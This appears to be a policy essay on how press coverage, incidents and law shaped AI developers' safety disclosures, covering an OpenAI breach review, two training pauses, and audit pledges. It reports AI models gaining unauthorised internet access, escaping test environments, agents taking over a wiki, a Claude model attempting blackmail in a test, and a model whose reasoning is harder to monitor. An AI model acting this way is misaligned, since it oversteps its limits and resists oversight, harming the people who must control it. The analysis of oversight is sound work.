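OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine what had happened, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI limited the researchers to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its San Francisco offices. Their review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, who researches AI policy, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Congressman Greg Casar also objected to the narrow scope.

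Most companies don't invite outsiders in, and doing so carried some risk of embarrassment. But the company under investigation chose which week would count. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider how much criticism would endanger it. Krueger is a critic of the industry and was one of the seven experts who graded companies for the index. Still, METR is in a similar position to a reporter who needs another interview with the chief executive, and it has even fewer companies to turn to.

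### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

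Unlike the changes that followed most stories about AI developers, these pauses interrupted valuable work. As a rough illustration, suppose that a developer spends $50 billion a year on computing and that a third of it goes on the work it pauses. Eleven days would then cost

**$50 billion ÷ 3 × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.5 billion**

The real loss could be smaller if the company uses the idle chips for something else, or larger if a competitor gets ahead. The first pause does not seem to have delayed products for long. By 7 September OpenAI was releasing Astra, a model that its own researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

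OpenAI says it also made lasting changes: its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, it has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures deal directly with what went wrong, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI, and outsiders would need access to its systems to check it.

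### Press, incident, law or self-interest

The dates suggest that incidents prompted the pauses more directly than headlines did. Reuters published its story about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki on 4 September. OpenAI responded with a disclosure framework, which required little of it, and continued training. It paused training 16 days after the story, when one of its models got onto the internet.

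OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that can leave its test environment might damage the company's own systems or expose its secrets, as the compromise of its infrastructure in July had shown.

No American law seems to have required a pause. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not even have required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. But the company could expect lawsuits, and in August fifteen state attorneys general had demanded that it stop the tests that led to the breach.

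There is still a good argument that publicity mattered. When OpenAI's agents took over the wiki in May and June, somebody eventually stopped them, but the company neither told the public nor announced a pause. In September, OpenAI halted its most important work for eleven days after a research model got only limited internet access. The breach, official inquiries and months of critical coverage came between the two incidents, and all of them made another escape more damaging to the company. But the models had also become more capable, so OpenAI may simply have been more frightened. With one company and two incidents, outsiders cannot separate these causes.

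The events of the summer and autumn also led AI companies to promise outside verification. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls on 30 September. As the title suggests, no court can enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

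Reporters can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the date it promised, so most of the companies will probably hire one. Reporters will have more trouble finding out what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants work to legal standards and can lose their licences. AI auditors do not yet belong to an equivalent profession.

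Another plan, for an industry body that would test advanced models before release, was under discussion before September's headlines, so they did not prompt it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began talks after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July.

### Whether bad headlines punish candour

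Hostile headlines about published test results may lead developers to publish less. Economists usually reply that withholding results also looks bad, because readers should suspect that a company with good results would have published them.

The reply works only if readers know that the company has results. Suppose that 100 models are about to be released and half are dangerous. If developers test all of them and publish only the good results, the 50 models without a published result are all dangerous, and readers can work this out. Now suppose that they test only half. They publish 25 good results and hide 25 bad ones, and the other 50 models have no result to publish. Of the 75 models without a published result, 50 are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is

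**50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67%**

A developer does better by hiding a bad result, because readers who see the result know the model is dangerous, while readers who don't see it put the chance at two in three. Requiring every developer to test its models would remove this advantage, even if publishing remained voluntary, as long as readers knew that everyone had complied.

Research on other companies is mixed on whether they disclose bad news early or hold it back. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that companies gave early warning of about a quarter of very bad earnings results, but of fewer than a tenth of other results. Early warning may reduce the risk of a lawsuit. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) found that share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, which suggests that managers released good news early and held bad news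 back. Investors eventually learn a company's earnings, but they may never learn the result of an AI safety test.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) offers a closer parallel, a mathematical model in which activists punish companies that publicise their environmental successes and hide their failures. In the model, the threat of punishment reduces misleading claims, but some companies respond by saying less about the environment.

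Some AI developers still disclose safety information after bad press. A year after the headlines about Claude's attempted blackmail in a test, Anthropic still had the best grade for information sharing in the index. OpenAI published its finding that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's, even though critics were bound to use it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five developers answered the institute's survey for the first time in 2025. Five answered again in 2026, after the companies had all received poor grades.

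The index itself gives companies a modest reason to be open. Information sharing is one of its six areas. If Anthropic's grade there fell from B+ to D−, or from 3.3 to 0.7 on the American scale, its overall score would fall by

**(3.3 − 0.7) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.43**

That would take it from 2.66 to 2.23, slightly below OpenAI.

Strict promises can discourage candour more than press coverage does. Under Anthropic's old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that this gave the company a reason not to admit it. The new policy removes much of that incentive, because Anthropic can now publish a report concluding that the risk is too high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would have.

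xAI is the best candidate for a company that criticism taught to keep quiet. It had answered the institute's survey in earlier editions, got poor grades and then did not answer in 2026, when its overall grade fell from D to F. But it may have had little to disclose, since the experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.
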